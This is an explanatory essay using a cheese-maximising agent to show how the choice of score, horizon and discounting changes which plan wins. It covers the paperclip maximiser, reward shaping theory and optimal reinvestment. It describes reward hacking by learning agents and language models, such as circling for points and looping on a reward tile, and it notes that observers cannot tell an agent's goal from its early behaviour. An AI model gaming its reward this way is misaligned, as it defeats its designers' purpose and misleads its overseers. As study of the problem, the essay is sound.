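# Maximising total cheese: proxy objectives summed over all of time

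## The cheese maximiser and the terms needed to describe it

A cheese maximiser is an imaginary agent, such as a very capable computer program, that chooses every action only by its effect on the total amount of cheese, counted over all of time. Writers on artificial intelligence use thought experiments like this one to study powerful systems with simple goals. Suppose a dairy owner wants her customers well fed. She can't easily measure how well fed they are, but she can weigh cheese, so she tells the agent to "maximise total cheese" and leaves it to work.

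The true objective is what the owner wants, whether or not she could ever write it down. The proxy objective is the measurable quantity she asks for in its place, here tonnes of cheese. The two can differ even in a small dairy. If it makes 100 tonnes and 30 rot in the warehouse, the proxy is 100 tonnes, but customers have eaten at most 70. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the true objective once somebody optimises it.

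Her instruction also does not specify what counts as cheese, over what period to count it, or how to combine amounts at different times. A human manager would fill these gaps from context, probably without noticing them. An agent that acts on a score needs a definite answer to each of these questions, and the code will contain one even if the designer does not choose it.

The score depends on the unit. Ten one-kilogram wheels weigh the same as one ten-kilogram wheel, but an agent scored on the number of wheels gets ten points for the first batch and one for the second. The score also depends on where the cheese is made and who owns it. If the dairy makes 10 tonnes more and drives out a rival that made 40, the dairy's total rises by 10 tonnes but the world's falls by 30. Even if the owner settles on tonnes of cheese from her own dairy, she still has to make the harder choices about time.

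### Flow, stock and the ways of adding up

Flow is cheese made per unit of time, written c(t) for the rate at time t. Stock is the cheese that exists at a given moment, written S(t). Cheese leaves the stock when people eat it, when it spoils and when something destroys it; call the combined rate of loss l(t). The stock at time T is then the opening stock plus everything made, less everything lost:

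S(T) = S(0) + ∫₀ᵀ c(t) dt − ∫₀ᵀ l(t) dt

A dairy that makes 100 tonnes a year and sells 70 to people who eat it adds 30 tonnes a year to its stock.

That dairy now runs for ten years, starting with an empty warehouse and losing no cheese to spoilage. It makes 100 tonnes every year. Customers eat 70 tonnes a year for the first five years and 120 tonnes a year for the next five, so the stock rises to 150 tonnes by the end of year five and falls to 50 by the end of year ten. "Total cheese" over the decade could mean any of the following.

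| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross production | ∫₀ᵀ c(t) dt | 1,000 tonnes |
| Snapshot score, final day | S(T) | 50 tonnes |
| Snapshot score, peak | max S(t), for t from 0 to T | 150 tonnes |
| Cheese-years | ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt | 875 tonne-years |

Gross production is all the cheese ever made, regardless of what later happens to it. A snapshot score is the stock at one moment, here either the last day or the peak. Cheese-years are the stock summed over time, so one tonne that lasts ten years counts as ten tonne-years. In the example, the stock averages 75 tonnes over the first five years and 100 tonnes over the next five, which gives 375 + 500 = 875 tonne-years.

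Multiplying each piece of cheese's weight by how long it exists before the count closes, then adding up the results, also gives 875. This sum equals the integral of the stock because a piece contributes its weight to S(t) for exactly as long as it exists. A piece therefore adds more cheese-years the longer it lasts, whereas its contribution to gross production depends only on its weight.

The customers in this example ate 950 tonnes, but no row of the table shows that number. Eating a wedge leaves gross production unchanged but reduces the stock, which lowers the final-day and cheese-year scores. It may also lower the peak score, depending on the date, but it never raises any of the four scores, so none of them measures the owner's purpose.

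Two further numbers complete the instruction. The horizon is the length of time over which the score counts: at 100 tonnes a year, gross production is 1,000 tonnes on a ten-year horizon and 10,000 on a hundred-year one. The discount rate is the rate at which later cheese counts for less than earlier cheese. With a continuous rate r, cheese made at time t carries the weight e^(−rt), and gross production becomes

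∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) c(t) dt

At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a tonne made ten years from now counts as about 0.61 of a tonne today, and the dairy's 1,000 tonnes count as about 787. A cheese-year score can apply the same weights to the stock. An owner who literally means "over all of time" has chosen a horizon with no end date, and by "total" she presumably means that every tonne counts equally, which is a discount rate of zero. With both choices, a dairy that never closes has no finite total.

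### Whole histories and single moments

It is natural to assume that an agent's score must be a running sum, with some cheese credited today and some more tomorrow. Decision theory does not require this. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for the outcomes it ranks higher, and the outcomes can be whole histories: everything that happens to the cheese from the first day to the last. A designer may build the number for a history out of separate numbers for its moments,

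U(history) = ∫₀ᵀ u(state at t) dt

but that is a decision about what to value. Gross production takes this form, with the flow as the value of each moment, and cheese-years take it with the stock.

The peak score cannot be written as a sum of yearly marks, as a two-year example shows. Suppose two plans leave the same stock in the first year, but in the second year one has 0 tonnes and the other has 5. If the score were a sum of yearly marks, the first year would add the same amount to both scores, and the ranking would depend only on the second year. But if both plans had 10 tonnes in the first year, both peaks are 10 and the plans tie. If both had nothing in the first year, the plan with 5 tonnes wins, so the ranking depends on the first year too.

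Some objectives of this kind are closer to what a shopkeeper would ask for. "Never run out" scores 1 for a history in which the stock always stays above zero and 0 for any other. Ten years with one empty day therefore score the same as ten years of empty shelves, which is harsh, but it shows how much a ranking of histories can differ from a total. Designers still often use sums. In reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent through rewards, the standard target is a sum of rewards over time, usually discounted. Sums are convenient and give credit at every step, but using them means assuming that a glut in one year makes up for a famine in another, which the dairy owner might reject.

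Plans have uncertain results, so the agent also needs a rule for risk. The usual rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, one plan might yield 1,000 tonnes for certain, while another yields 2,500 tonnes or nothing on the toss of a coin. If utility equals tonnes, the gamble has an expected utility of 1,250 and the safe plan 1,000, so the agent gambles. If utility equals the square root of tonnes, the gamble has an expected utility of 25 and the safe plan about 31.6, so the agent declines the gamble. Both agents prefer more cheese to less, so "maximise total cheese" could describe either, although most people who picture a maximiser have the first in mind.

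### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known example of this type comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, whose sole goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". He used the example to illustrate that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. It returns later in the paper as an accident, in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in the goal system and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

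It is uncertain who first thought of the paperclip example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, mentioned a machine intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips in a message to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, more than four months before the conference at which Bostrom presented his paper. Conference papers are usually written well in advance, so these dates do not show who had the idea first, and the two men knew each other's work.

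People also disagree about what the paperclip example teaches. Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon report in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, that many people took it as a story about humans who told a machine to make paperclips and should have told it something else. Specialists call this a failure of outer alignment. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which humans train the machine towards one goal and its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them. The dairy example is clearly a failure of outer alignment. It assumes that the agent pursues the quantity the owner named, so it can't show whether training would produce such an agent.

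Published statements of the paperclip goal differ on the point that the dairy owner left open. Bostrom's 2003 wording is a gross production score. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) instead describes maximising the "total number of paperclips in its future lightcone", which is the region of space and time that the agent's actions could reach. This phrase most naturally counts each clip once, however long it lasts. Multicore and colleagues describe an agent that maximises the number "in its collection", which is a stock. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the most exact version, in which utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. With tonnes in place of clips and years in place of seconds, this is the cheese-year score with no discounting and the longest horizon physics allows. Linearity also determines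 the agent's attitude to risk, since such an agent takes whichever action it expects to lead to more paperclips. Yudkowsky allows for an agent of limited powers that picks the best of the actions it has managed to evaluate, even if a better plan exists.

These differences seldom matter for paperclips, because a steel clip lasts for decades and nobody consumes it. Cheese spoils or gets eaten, so the amount made soon exceeds the amount in existence. Cheese also differs from paperclips in its link to human welfare. Multicore and colleagues distinguish goals that are nearly worthless to people, such as paperclips, from goals that serve as a proxy for human welfare. In their example of a proxy, a machine told to increase smiling as a stand-in for happiness could reshape every human face. The dairy owner's cheese is a proxy in that sense, since she chose it as a sign that people have enough to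 eat.

### What such examples are for

According to Multicore and colleagues, paperclips suited the thought experiment because a paperclip maximiser is very unlikely to be built and its goal carries little apparent danger or emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Since the example involves neither malice nor a noble cause, any harm in it must come from the goal and the agent's ability to pursue it.

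The example depends on one philosophical claim, that great intelligence can go with a trivial goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with minor exceptions, an agent of any intelligence could in principle have any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An agent could have this skill in abundance and lack whatever else full rationality involves, so a reader can accept the thesis and still think that a fully rational being would see endless cheese as pointless. The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal may still be hard in practice, though he thinks a simple goal would be easier to build in than humanlike values.

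Yudkowsky (2004) discussed the idea with Keith Henson on another mailing list, SL4, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*. The exchange started from the claim that an agent can learn all it needs to turn everything in sight into paperclips while its target stays constant and "only the aim gets updated". Henson replied that if the agent began to think about what paperclips are for, it might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, and end up making magnetic media. But the agent would drift this way only if it cared about keeping documents together, which is the office's true objective and appears nowhere in the agent's goal. The dairy's agent may likewise fully understand that the owner wants her customers fed. This knowledge helps it predict her, but changes its plan only where her reactions affect the tonnage.

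Richard Loosemore, of Wells College, makes a more sweeping objection. He argues that a whole class of predicted AI disasters is logically incoherent, and that an unstable machine of this sort would most likely detect the contradiction in its own design and modify itself to be safe. His targets include machines that behave terribly even though people programmed them to be friendly. Even if he is right about those machines, his argument hardly applies to the dairy's agent, which has no instruction to be friendly and so nothing for the cheese goal to contradict. Bostrom gives a reason to expect the agent to keep its goal. An agent judges its options by the goals it has when it chooses, so this one would usually judge it a bad move to swap the cheese goal for a kinder one.

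### The giant cheesecake fallacy

The cheese maximiser is easy to confuse with a well-known argument about cheesecake in the literature on AI risk. Yudkowsky included that argument in a chapter he drafted in 2006, and *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, by Vladimir_Nesov and Grognor, reproduces the passage. Somebody reasons that the size of the cheesecake you can make depends on your intelligence, that a superintelligence could therefore make cheesecakes as big as cities, and that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The mistake is to infer what a machine will do from what it could do, without explaining why it would want to.

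Optimists and pessimists both make this mistake. The longer wording in LessWrong's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* gives an example of each: a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so we should not build it; a powerful AI could develop medicines that save millions of lives, so we should. Both arguments rest on the unstated assumption that the AI would choose to do what it could do. Elsewhere in the same draft, Yudkowsky (2006) traces the habit to anthropomorphism, which leads people to think they can predict a system's behaviour just from knowing that it is intelligent. Possible designs vary too widely for that, and two AI systems might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

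The cheese maximiser example avoids this fallacy because the agent's motive is a premise, supplied by its owner. The warning still applies to each later step. The agent's ability to drain the valley's river is no reason to think that it will. To conclude that, we have to show that draining the river leads to more cheese, under the agent's particular score, than leaving it alone.

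## How the way of counting changes what scores best

Suppose the dairy's agent starts with an empty store and has ten days to make cheese. A clerk counts the wheels every night. The agent can follow one of three plans. Under Feast, it spends nine days preparing and makes 100 wheels on day 10. Under Cellar, it makes 20 wheels on day 1 and keeps them. Under Churn, it makes 30 wheels every day, melts them down before the clerk arrives and reuses the material for the next day's batch. Nobody eats any of the cheese, and none of it spoils.

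| Score | Feast | Cellar | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross production | 100 | 20 | 300 |
| Snapshot score, final night | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Snapshot score, peak | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Wheel-nights | 100 | 200 | 0 |

Wheel-nights are the sum of the ten nightly counts, a smaller-scale version of cheese-years. Churn scores best on gross production, Feast on either snapshot score, and Cellar on wheel-nights. An agent that carries out "maximise total cheese" without error could therefore follow any of these plans, depending on which formula the programmer wrote.

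Cellar wins on wheel-nights only because the clerk counts at night and stops after day 10. If he came each day before the melting instead, he would find 30 wheels under Churn every time, and Churn would lead with 300 wheel-nights. If he kept counting at night for two more nights, while Feast and Cellar both kept their wheels, Feast would have 300 wheel-nights and Cellar 240.

Each score fits some human purpose. Gross production suits a training dairy, where apprentices need practice and nobody minds what happens to the cheese. The final-night snapshot suits a wedding on day 10, and the peak suits an attempt at the record for the largest cheese display, which could take place on any day. Wheel-nights suit a town that keeps a reserve against a siege. If the siege is equally likely to begin on any of the ten nights, the expected number of wheels in store when it begins is the wheel-nights divided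 by ten, which is 20 for Cellar, 10 for Feast and none for Churn. The town would also care that Feast leaves it with nothing on nine of the ten nights, which the average doesn't show.

The owner in the first section wanted to feed her customers. Suppose they ate Churn's 30 wheels every evening, so the agent had nothing to melt and had to buy fresh milk. Every number in the Churn column would stay the same, even though the plan would now feed the town far better than its rivals.

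### Two meanings of "instantaneous"

An instruction to maximise the cheese "at an instant" could mean two very different things. It could mean using a snapshot score, which counts only the cheese at one moment and lets the agent prepare for that moment for as long as it likes. Feast scores best on the final night because the agent makes nothing for nine days, and investment before production can take much more extreme forms. The instruction could also mean making the agent myopic, so that it chooses each step for its immediate score and ignores later effects.

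On the first day, a myopic agent that earns a point for each wheel in store that night picks Cellar, which earns 20 points, over Feast and Churn, which earn none. If it earns a point for each wheel made that day, it picks Churn. An agent that looks ahead over ten nights makes the same choices. Over twelve nights, the far-sighted agent would switch from Cellar to Feast to maximise wheel-nights, but the myopic one would still pick Cellar because Feast still earns nothing on the first night.

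A myopic agent scored only on the final-night snapshot earns zero for every action on the first nine days. It therefore has no reason to prefer preparation to idleness, and it reaches day 10 with whatever it happens to have. Long-range planning has to come from the agent, whatever moment is scored. This is why training agents to be myopic is one of the proposed safeguards.

The time at which performance is measured affects which behaviour scores best. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, consider a robot that vacuums a floor. If its owner measures only the dirt it collects in the first hour of the day, a robot that starts fast and then stops scores higher than one that works steadily. They recommend measuring over the long run, whether that means an eight-hour shift or a lifetime.

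### Paying the agent step by step

Agents that learn from rewards usually receive them at every step, so a designer has to turn the chosen score into a series of payments. Write S₀ for the opening stock and Sₙ for the stock on night n. On day n the agent makes mₙ wheels and destroys dₙ, so that

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + mₙ − dₙ

Suppose first that the owner pays one point for each wheel of net change in the stock, and takes a point back when the stock falls. Over N days the payments add up to

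(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (S_N − S_{N−1}) = S_N − S₀

Each intermediate stock appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel in what is called a telescoping sum. Although the agent is scored every night, its total depends only on the starting and final stocks, and matches the score from a single snapshot on the final night. Cellar earns 20 points on the first night and nothing afterwards, Feast earns 100 on the last night, and Churn earns nothing.

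Rewarding the agent for the whole stock each night gives a different total, the wheel-nights score, S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N. A wheel that the agent makes on day 1 and keeps earns ten points by the end of day 10, while one made on day 10 earns one. This score favours cheese that is made early and lasts.

The third possibility is to pay for each wheel made and charge nothing for wheels destroyed. Adding up the stock equation over all N days shows what this rewards:

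m₁ + … + m_N = (S_N − S₀) + (d₁ + … + d_N)

Gross production equals the net change in stock plus the amount destroyed. If two plans end with the same stock, the one that destroys more cheese scores higher, because it must have made more. All 300 of Churn's points come from wheels that were later destroyed.

A partial charge may not be enough to stop this. If the owner takes back half a point for each wheel melted, Churn still earns 150 points against Feast's 100. Feast overtakes it only when the charge passes two-thirds of a point. A full charge makes the loop worthless, but if it also applies to cheese that people eat, feeding a customer earns nothing. The owner would have to charge only for melted wheels, so the clerk would need to find out what happened to each missing wheel.

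### The vacuum cleaner, the bicycle and the boat

Loops of this kind appeared in writing about AI long before anyone could build a capable general-purpose agent. In a footnote to the vacuum example, Russell and Norvig warn that if an owner measures success by the dirt collected, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the robot instead cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again, which is closer to Churn. In both versions, the dirt collected is the robot's gross production.

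The later edition proposes one point for each clean square of floor at each time step, perhaps with penalties for electricity and noise. This works like counting wheel-nights, with clean squares in place of cheese, so dumping the dirt now loses points. In a two-square world where clean squares stay clean, a robot can still get the top score if it cleans both squares and then rolls pointlessly back and forth for ever, unless the score also penalises movement. According to the 1995 footnote, someone might start with the worse measure because weighing the collected dirt is easier than finding out how clean the floor is.

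The vacuum cleaner was a thought experiment, but within three years of the first edition a real learning agent had found a similar loop. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. This is hard to learn from a single reward on arrival, because an untrained agent almost never arrives. They therefore used reward shaping, which adds extra rewards along the way to guide the learner. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account of the result. At first they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned rewards on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing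 on the other half.

Klassen also gives a simple example of the loop. Each step loses one point and reaching the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds three points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns two points and a step back loses one, so stepping forward and then back leaves the rider in the same place with one more point. Enough repetitions earn more than the 100 points for arriving. If the designer also subtracts three points for each step back, the pair of steps loses two points, as it did before the bonus, and the rider scores best by going straight to the goal.

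The third classic case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route rather than by progressing round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Unlike Churn, the agent did not need to undo its own work, because the game replaced the targets without penalty.

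DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the highest-scoring behaviour from finishing the race to going in circles. In OpenAI's slightly different account, its researchers used the game's built-in score and assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing. Either way, the score was a proxy, and the agent's success in the lagoon is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy in a way the designers did not want.

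Language models can fall into the same kind of loop. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes tests on Boat Race, a small grid track where a boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the intended direction. In one run, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile, and continued after noting the back-and-forth movement in its written reasoning. The prompt had not told it to complete laps. Qwen2.5 models trained on the visible reward settled into the same loop. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions ended with about 22 points of visible reward, but scored near zero on a hidden measure of real progress.

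Çağatan and Zhao attribute this mainly to poor exploration, since the trained models never tried the better route. Their figures suggest that the reward also gave little incentive to switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps with no training on the track, averaged about 48 points on the hidden score but 24 on the visible one. If the runs were of similar length, switching from the loop to laps would have gained a trained model roughly two visible points.

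### Extra rewards that leave the best plan alone

The repair in the bicycle example, charging for each retreat as much as the agent earned for the advance, is a case of a general theorem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing what the agent ought to do. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The designer picks a potential, which is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and for a move from state s to state s′ adds the reward

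F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If the potential is the stock of cheese and γ is 1, this is the reward for net change in stock.

With discounting, the extra γ in the formula matters. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the owner pays for plain net change. The agent makes 30 wheels today for 30 points, then melts them tomorrow at a cost of 30 points, worth 27 today. It has gained three points by holding some cheese overnight. Under the formula above, it receives 0.9 × 30 = 27 points today and loses 30 tomorrow, also worth 27 today, so the cycle earns nothing. Over N steps the added rewards telescope again, to

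γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Under the right conditions the first term vanishes. The second depends only on the starting state, so the extra rewards change every policy's score by the same amount. A policy is therefore optimal with the added rewards exactly when it is optimal without them, as the theorem guarantees. Klassen points out that this equal shift also keeps near-optimal policies near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a limited converse, that any other added reward of this type, apart from a positive rescaling of the original, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the process. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that lacked the potential form.

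The conditions concern how the process ends. If it has no set end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the discount factor to be below 1 and the potential to stay within fixed bounds, so that γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. Without discounting, Klassen assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state that the agent can't leave and that gives no further reward, and the potential there must be zero. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that with a fixed cut-off, the term for the last state remains and depends on what the agent did, so the best plan with the extra reward may not be the best plan without it.

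Suppose that over the dairy's ten days, the owner gives the agent one point for each wheel served to wedding guests on day 10. To help it learn, she also adds a point for each wheel that enters the stock and subtracts one for each wheel that leaves, with no discounting. Serving a wheel then earns one point and loses another, so the agent no longer has any reason to serve the guests.

The usual fix, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits to Grześ, is to set the potential to zero in every final state. In the dairy, the last shaping reward then subtracts the value of the previous night's stock, whatever the agent does on the last day, so serving a wheel is worth a full point again. But if the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, every run that misses it now ends with the same total, and a failed run that came close scores no better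 than one that made no progress.

Later work has widened the theorem. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the potential may also depend on the date, so the owner could value stock more highly as the wedding approaches. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes to a reward that keep the optimal policies the same. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares rewarding a state with rewarding improvement in it, using a robot locomotion task. Direct shaping rewards the current value of the potential at every step, as the wheel-nights score does with stock, while the potential-based form rewards gains.

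The guarantee has two limits that matter for the cheese maximiser. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that single steps round a loop can still earn reward, even though the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best over the whole run. A myopic agent considers only the single step, so in the discounted example it would take the 27 points for making cheese and ignore the later loss. The theorem also preserves the best policy under the designer's original reward, even if that reward was badly chosen. A potential based on distance along the course would help a boat whose original reward was for finishing the race. If the original reward is for targets hit, or for gross production of cheese, added rewards of this form leave the lagoon and the Churn plan as attractive as before.

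### Timeline utilitarianism

Utilitarians face a version of the same choice. They rank outcomes by the well-being in them, and have long argued about whether to total it or average it across people. They also need a rule for combining the moments of a history, and "timeline utilitarianism" is an informal name for theories that state one. The total view adds up the well-being of all moments, as wheel-nights add up the nightly stock. The average view divides that sum by the number of moments. A peak view would rank a history by its best moment alone.

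Suppose one history has well-being at 8 for a single period, after which everything ends, and another has the same first period followed by a second at 5, which is lower but still good. The longer history scores higher on the total view, 13 to 8, while the shorter one scores higher on the average view, 8 to 6.5. They tie on the peak view. The total and average views can disagree here only because the histories differ in length. The dairy's run is fixed at ten nights, so averaging divides every wheel-night score by ten and Cellar still scores highest.

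Each view has consequences that many people find hard to accept. On the total view, a long enough run of barely good moments outranks a short, splendid history. The average view avoids this, but it implies that adding a good period can make a history worse if that period is less good than what came before. It also implies that adding more misery can improve a miserable history, if the added misery is milder than the average. Under the peak view, only the best moment counts, so no amount of suffering at other times affects the ranking. Most people who call themselves total utilitarians add up well-being across both people and time, often without noticing that these are separate decisions. Somebody could add up the well-being of everyone alive at each moment, then average those totals over time.

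Even people who agree on one of these views may feel that it ignores how performance is spread over time. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* compares two cleaning robots that achieve the same average cleanliness, one by doing a mediocre job all the time and the other by working hard between long breaks. It asks whether a life of highs and lows is better than a "safe but humdrum" one, and leaves the answer to the reader. When the sums are equal, both the total and the average give the two robots the same score. Anyone who prefers steadiness for its own sake has to score the pattern of the whole history, as the "never run out" objective does.

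Snapshot counts are also ambiguous at the scale Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind, where an agent spreads far into space. In relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same moment depends on the observer's motion, so the amount of cheese that exists "now" can differ between observers. All observers agree on the number of wheels ever made, and on the sum of their lifetimes if each wheel's lifetime is measured by a clock travelling with it.

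## When to build factories and when to make cheese

The Feast plan spends nine days preparing and makes all its cheese on the tenth. The example fixed both its output and its preparation time, but an agent running a real dairy has to work these out. If today's output can go into equipment that raises tomorrow's output, making cheese now means less cheese later. The agent has to find when making cheese becomes a better use of its resources than building equipment.

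### The reinvestment model

Call the milk, labour and money needed for one tonne of cheese a tonne of output. The dairy's capacity k is the number of tonnes of output it can produce in a year, and it starts at 1. At every moment the agent spends a share u of its output on new factories and turns the rest into cheese:

k′ = g·u·k

c = (1 − u)·k

Here k′ is the rate at which capacity grows, and g is the return on investment, so each tonne of output spent on building adds g tonnes a year of capacity. Let g be 10 per cent a year and the horizon T be 100 years. Factories never wear out, and nobody can turn them back into cheese.

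The myopic agent makes cheese from the first day and never builds anything, so it ends the century with a gross production of 100 tonnes. A manager who always reinvests half the output produces about 1,474 tonnes. An agent that reinvests everything for 90 years has a capacity of e⁹, or about 8,103 tonnes a year, when it starts making cheese. Ten years at that rate give about 81,000 tonnes, the highest gross production possible in this model.

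The problem is a standard textbook exercise. Calogero (2020), in *Notes on Optimal Control Theory*, describes a factory that can sell its product at a fixed price or reinvest it, and asks which plan gives the highest total sales by a fixed date. In that version g equals 1, and the best plan is to reinvest everything until one unit of time before the end, then sell everything.

### Putting a price on capacity

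Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that finds the best way to steer something over time, with classic problems such as landing a spacecraft on the moon with the least fuel. Here the state is the dairy's capacity, which the agent can change only gradually, and the control is the share u, which it can reset at any moment. Each choice affects what the agent can do later, so choosing the best immediate result at each moment produces only the myopic agent's 100 tonnes.

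The maximum principle, developed by the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues, deals with this by putting a price on the state. Let λ(t) be the amount that one more unit of capacity at time t would add to the final score, if the agent used it as well as possible from then on. The agent can then judge each moment separately, provided it counts new capacity at this price alongside the cheese it makes:

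(1 − u)k + λ·g·u·k = k·[1 + u(gλ − 1)]

A tonne of output is worth 1 as cheese and gλ as new capacity. If gλ is above 1, the right-hand side is largest when u is 1, so the agent reinvests everything. If gλ is below 1, it reinvests nothing. Splitting output between cheese and new capacity is equally good only when gλ equals 1, which in this model happens for a single instant.

To find the price, work backwards from the end. At time T a new factory is worth nothing, because it has no time left to make cheese. Shortly before that, the best use of a factory is to make cheese until the end, so with T − t years left a unit of capacity is worth T − t tonnes. Building beats making cheese once g(T − t) exceeds 1. The agent should therefore switch at

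T − 1/g

which is year 90. At a 10 per cent return, a factory takes ten years to produce as much as it cost, so the agent builds for as long as a new factory can pay for itself before the count closes. Going further back only strengthens the case for building, since a factory can then help to build other factories.

The formula for the total gives the same date. If the agent switches at time s, its gross production is e^(gs)·(T − s), which is greatest when T − s equals 1/g. This calculation considers only plans with one switch, whereas the price argument covers every pattern of saving. Pontryagin's conditions can hold for plans that are not optimal, so Calogero confirms the result with a separate test.

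If the horizon T is 1/g or less, no factory can produce more cheese than the agent gave up to build it, so the best plan is to build none and make cheese from the first day. With a return of 10 per cent and a ten-year horizon, for example, the far-sighted agent would act exactly like the myopic one.

Over a century, a tonne of output reinvested on the first day leads to about 8,103 tonnes of cheese. If the owner asks the agent to feed her customers one tonne of cheese that day, doing so reduces gross production by about 8,102 tonnes.

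### Switching dates for other scores

The same comparison works for other scores, once the value of a tonne of cheese is adjusted for when the agent makes it. Suppose that nobody eats the cheese. Under a cheese-year score without spoilage, a tonne made with τ years left counts as τ tonne-years. A unit of capacity that makes cheese over those τ years earns τ²/2 tonne-years, because the cheese it makes early counts for longer than the cheese it makes late. The agent should switch when

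g·τ²/2 = τ, so τ = 2/g

The cheese-year maximiser therefore starts making cheese at T − 2/g, or year 80.

Now suppose that the score is the stock on the final day, and that cheese spoils at a rate d. A tonne made with τ years left has shrunk to e^(−dτ) tonnes by the end, while a unit of capacity used for cheese adds (1 − e^(−dτ))/d tonnes to the final stock. Setting the two uses equal gives

g·(1 − e^(−dτ))/d = e^(−dτ), so τ = ln(1 + d/g)/d

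With 10 per cent spoilage, τ is about 6.9 years and the agent switches to making cheese at about year 93. Cheese made early would mostly rot before it was counted, so the agent builds factories for longer. As d falls towards zero, τ approaches 1/g, because without spoilage or eating the final stock equals gross production.

| Plan | Gross production (tonnes) | Cheese-years, no spoilage (tonne-years) | Final stock, 10% spoilage (tonnes) |
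|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese from the first day | 100 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Switch at year 80 | 59,600 | 596,000 | 25,800 |
| Switch at year 90 | 81,000 | 405,000 | 51,200 |
| Switch at about year 93 | 76,300 | 265,000 | 55,100 |

Switching at year 80 instead of year 90 reduces gross production by about a quarter but increases tonne-years by nearly half. With spoilage of 10 per cent a year, the cheese-year maximiser would wait until about year 84 to switch, because early cheese would no longer last long enough to add as many tonne-years.

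An agent scored on gross production may also have to switch at year 80 if its dairy needs an extra stage of production. Calogero solves a model in which one sector of an economy makes investment goods, which can expand either sector, and another makes consumer goods. The planner maximises total consumption by putting all investment into the first sector until T − 2/α, where α corresponds to g, and into the second from then on. The mathematics is the same as for cheese-years. The agent spends 80 years building machines that build machines, then 20 years building cheese plants.

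### Eighty years without cheese

The agents in the last three rows of the table behave identically for 80 years, making no cheese and expanding as fast as they can. An owner who watched for 50 years could not tell which of the three scores her agent was maximising. An agent that wanted paperclips would also reinvest everything at first if the same factories could make them. So would an agent that valued factories for their own sake, and its behaviour would differ only once the other agents stopped building.

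Players of the browser game Cookie Clicker face the same choice, since they earn cookies and can spend them on items that produce more cookies. *Cookie Clicker* (Demaine, Ito and colleagues, 2018) analyses how to reach a target number of cookies as fast as possible. It proves that the best strategy has a buying phase, in which the player buys each chosen item as soon as they can afford it, followed by a waiting phase with no purchases. With one type of item at a fixed price, the waiting phase lasts about as long as an item takes to earn back its price, which matches the dairy's 1/g. The paper also considers a player whose target is a rate of production. That player keeps buying until the end, so the two players could look the same for most of the game.

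Output is therefore a poor early test of the goal. By year 80 the myopic agent has made 80 tonnes of cheese and the three far-sighted agents have made none. Somebody judging them by output would conclude that only the myopic agent cares about cheese. The owner might learn more from the equipment, because cheese vats are evidence of what the agent plans to make. General-purpose machine tools reveal very little about that, however, and in the two-sector model the vats do not appear until year 80.

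All this depends on the assumptions of the model, and some of them matter much more than others.

### Limits on growth

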